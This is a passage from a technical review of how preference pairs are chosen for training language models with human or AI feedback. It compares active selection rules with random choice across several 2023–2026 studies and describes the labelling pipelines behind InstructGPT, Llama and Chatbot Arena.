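They tested it on two models with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 both to label pairs and to judge the trained policies. On film reviews, the rule reached an 82% win rate with 256 labels, against 76% for random choice. Random choice reached 84% with 512, so the rule saved less than half the labels at that point. On summaries, the win rates after 512 labels were 60% for the rule and 56% for random choice. The first batch of 128 showed no clear difference on either task, as expected when every pair is still a predicted tie.

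*CoAct* (2026) credits Muldrew and colleagues with a baseline that picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is the reverse of their rule. Comparing later tests therefore requires checking whether each one picked the pairs with the highest or lowest certainty.

### A larger test against random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that filters prompts by entropy. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses throughout training. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and three reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family provided the labels. The table counts the settings in which each method had the higher average win rate over three runs.

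| Source of labels | Random choice higher | Selection rule higher |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences were small, but with GPT-5 judges, random choice led by 3 to 19 percentage points. When the full GPT-5 model labelled pairs for the 7-billion-parameter policy, the selection rule produced a policy that beat its starting point in 49% of comparisons, while random choice produced one that did so in 55%.

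Broken models sometimes had high win rates. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver's labels, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, while the reported win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

On that measure, the rule helped Gemma-2B in the harmlessness task. Average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with Beaver's labels and 12.4 with DeBERTa's under random choice, but hardly changed under the rule. Results varied widely between runs, however, and one collapsed run in three would produce a drop about as large as the Beaver one. The rule also didn't help on every task. On general instructions with Skywork's labels, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. With DeBERTa's labels, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under the rule and none under random choice.

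Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it. The extra time is a strong objection to the rule when AI labels cost a cent or two. If people supplied the labels, three more minutes of computing would cost little compared with a batch of their answers, so the rule's failure to raise win rates is the more important result.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough for random choice to work well. That agrees with the prediction for a pool from one policy. But a poor selection rule would produce the same result, and distinguishing the two explanations would require testing a D-optimal rule on the same pool.

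### A pool of thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a far more varied pool. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule picked one pair of responses for each prompt, and a large language model, Qwen 3 235B, supplied the preference by scoring responses from 1 to 5. Some rules used an ensemble of 20 small networks to predict each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction.

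| Rule | Pair it selects | Average score, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.52 / 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4.75 / 3.81 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response over a 0.6-billion one's | 4.55 / 2.92 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible win rates | 3.67 / 3.16 |
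| DTS | Two responses that could each be the best | 4.86 / 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | Best response in the worst case, and its toughest rival | 4.86 / 4.68 |
| DRTS | One response that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 4.75 / 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | Highest plausible win rate | 4.71 / 2.11 |

The new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are also designed to find large quality gaps, but they need only two judged responses per prompt, whereas MaxMin needs all 30 judged.

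Melikidze and colleagues then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on each dataset, and separately trained a reward model. The main results are below, in percentage points gained over the starting model.

| Rule | Maths | Following instructions | Truthfulness | AlpacaEval 2 | Policy average | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
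| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
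| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs, or one third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection. Design theory is about the reward model's weights, so the one-third reduction is the one to compare with the ceiling. It would be below a ceiling of one half.

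Even that saving is uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the ensemble-based rules on the same benchmarks shown in the table, choosing from 12 combinations of settings for each, while random choice had no such settings to tune. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward-model gain averaged 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice in the main table. The policy gains held up better, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

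They also varied the pool of models for DRTS. The policy gained 11.2 points with all 30 models, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, 7.3 with the 15 smallest, and only 1.7 with the 15 largest. Variety in the pool matters for this policy. However, they didn't run random choice on each pool, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of selection from that of the pool itself.

### Why large quality gaps train good policies

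The two new rules build on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. It holds that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better ones than either. In one experiment, they started with a model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, whereas training it instead by DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.

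Geng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They assumed, without labelling the pairs, that the larger model's response was better, which matched GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as with the much more expensive Tülu 3 preference data (63.0).

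Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models to test how much the quality gap matters. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the strong 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, made the trained model worse. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in those pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the weaker policy to avoid good behaviour.

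The delta learning hypothesis and the information criteria serve different purposes. In delta learning, the developer already has a good idea which response is better and uses the pair to push the policy in that direction, not to learn from the answer. DeltaQwen, for example, needed no labels and gave the highest policy average, but its reward model was by far the worst, 18 points behind random choice. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in a dataset that always pairs the same two models.

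A developer therefore has little reason to pay raters for pairs whose answers are already clear. They could add such pairs to DPO training for free and spend the label budget on pairs whose answers are in doubt.

The two aims also overlap, since information about the strength of a known preference peaks at a 92% win rate. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would beat three other models on two preference datasets. The estimates were 72% to 75% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 90% to 93% against a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 98% to 99% against a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If those rates applied to every prompt, the pairing with the 1-billion-parameter model would be close to the peak, and each of the others would give roughly 40% to 70% of the maximum information.

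DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice on both measures, which theory helps explain. Both methods search for the best response, so they keep pairing two excellent ones. The preferred and rejected responses in their pairs differed by less than 0.3 points on average, and many probably had similar features too.

InfoMax comes closest to an information criterion, and its reward model outperformed one trained on randomly chosen comparisons, but by less than the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. InfoMax adds the uncertainties of the two responses' rewards. If two near-duplicates both have uncertain rewards, it treats their comparison as highly uncertain, although the errors in their rewards would mostly cancel. Using the variance of the difference between the two rewards would correct this.

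The advantage of large gaps also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, DRTS gained 18.1 points and random choice 16.6. The difference of 1.5 points equals the standard deviation across seeds in a separate test. Random choice needed a large dataset to reach that gain, so selection still helped on a small budget.

### Savings that exceed the ceiling

Some published savings are far larger than one half. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000, and extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

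This doesn't contradict the ceiling, which applies to ways of choosing from one fixed pool. Asghari and colleagues also changed the pool, because they updated the reward model and the policy as answers arrived, whereas the baseline learned from data collected beforehand. They also modelled the uncertainty in the reward, chose what to explore by how informative it would be, and added a small positive amount to each training signal. The tenfold figure is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much came from choosing better comparisons.

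In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated comparisons among 100 items, pairing them as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar records. Their best version, Swiss InfoGain, pairs the items with the largest p(1 − p) and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it, which they describe as an 86% gain in data efficiency.

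Better pairs can explain only part of that. With the assumed spread of scores, an evenly matched pair gives about 1.5 times as much information as a random pair, which would reduce the number of labels needed by roughly a third. Swiss InfoGain also matched the true scores more closely than methods that used all 4,950 possible pairs, even though those pairs contain more information in total than 2,500 perfectly even pairs. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how each method turns answers into scores.

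The items had no features, so near-duplicates couldn't arise. The study therefore supports Swiss pairing for ranking a fixed set of responses, but not for training a reward model that must score new ones.

### Who answered the comparisons

Most of these tests replaced human raters with a program.

| Test | Source of the labels | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
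| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 judges | The same judges, and benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen 3 235B | Benchmarks |
| Geng and colleagues | None; the larger model wins | Benchmarks |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Simulated answers | Known true scores |
| Shen and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |
| Liu and colleagues, on PRISM | Existing human scores | Existing human scores |
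| Du and colleagues | AI judges and existing human votes | Existing human votes |
| Han and colleagues, on Anthropic HH | Existing human labels | GPT-4.1 |

In the last three tests, the researchers applied designs to data that people had already supplied. None of the nine tests had people answer comparisons of language-model responses that a design had just selected.

AI judges are more consistent than people. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 50 pairs twice, and it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), a study of how to order prompts when people compare two language models, human annotators agreed with one another about 70% of the time. GPT-4 may judge a near-duplicate pair consistently even when a group of people would split almost evenly, so tests with AI judges may underestimate the harm from choosing such pairs.

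### How developers choose pairs for people

Published pipelines rarely use a design criterion. Han and colleagues describe the usual practice as generating a few responses to each prompt and labelling either one pair or every pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank four to nine responses at a time. OpenAI then trained the reward model on all the pairs that each ranking implied.

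Ranking saves reading time, but the resulting pairs carry overlapping information. Nine responses make 36 pairs, yet their feature differences span at most eight dimensions, and a full ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. When the developers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Lambert adds that averaging over those pairs stops prompts with more responses from dominating training.

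For Llama 2, Meta had annotators write a prompt and choose between two responses. To make the responses more diverse, Meta sampled them from two different versions of the model, with varying amounts of randomness (*Llama 2*, 2023). It also collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it has seen.

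For Llama 3's image and video abilities, Meta drew responses from a pool of its best recent models and updated the pool weekly, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Raters recorded their preference on a seven-point scale and could correct the better response. Both pipelines widen the pool, in line with the theory, but neither description includes a rule for choosing the most informative pairs from it.

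Chatbot Arena does use such a rule, to rank language models. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site decides which two models answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, choose each pair of models with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance. This is how much one more vote should narrow the confidence interval for that pair. The rule favours evenly matched models, because their votes vary most, and pairs with few votes.

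The preference for close matches weakens as votes accumulate. Suppose v is the variance of one vote, p(1 − p). With equal numbers of votes, an evenly matched pair is 1.7 times as likely to come up as a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time. But extra votes make the even pair less likely to come up again, so in the long run it gets only about 23% more votes. The actual shares may differ because Chiang and colleagues estimate v from reweighted votes. They also weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability when they fit the scores.

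The rule evaluates each pair separately, so it doesn't measure how a vote on one pair would improve the rest of the ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the rule with a method that rates each possible vote by its predicted effect on the uncertainty in one chosen model's score.

A more specific goal can make selection more useful here too. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) aims to identify the single best model. Its sampling rule picks a pair containing at least one model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best 90% of the time, and a random pair otherwise. Compared with uniform sampling, this raised the rate of certifying the best model from 38% to 52%. Keeping the sampling rule but switching to the paper's own estimator raised the rate to 74%, a larger gain than the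 one from choosing better pairs.
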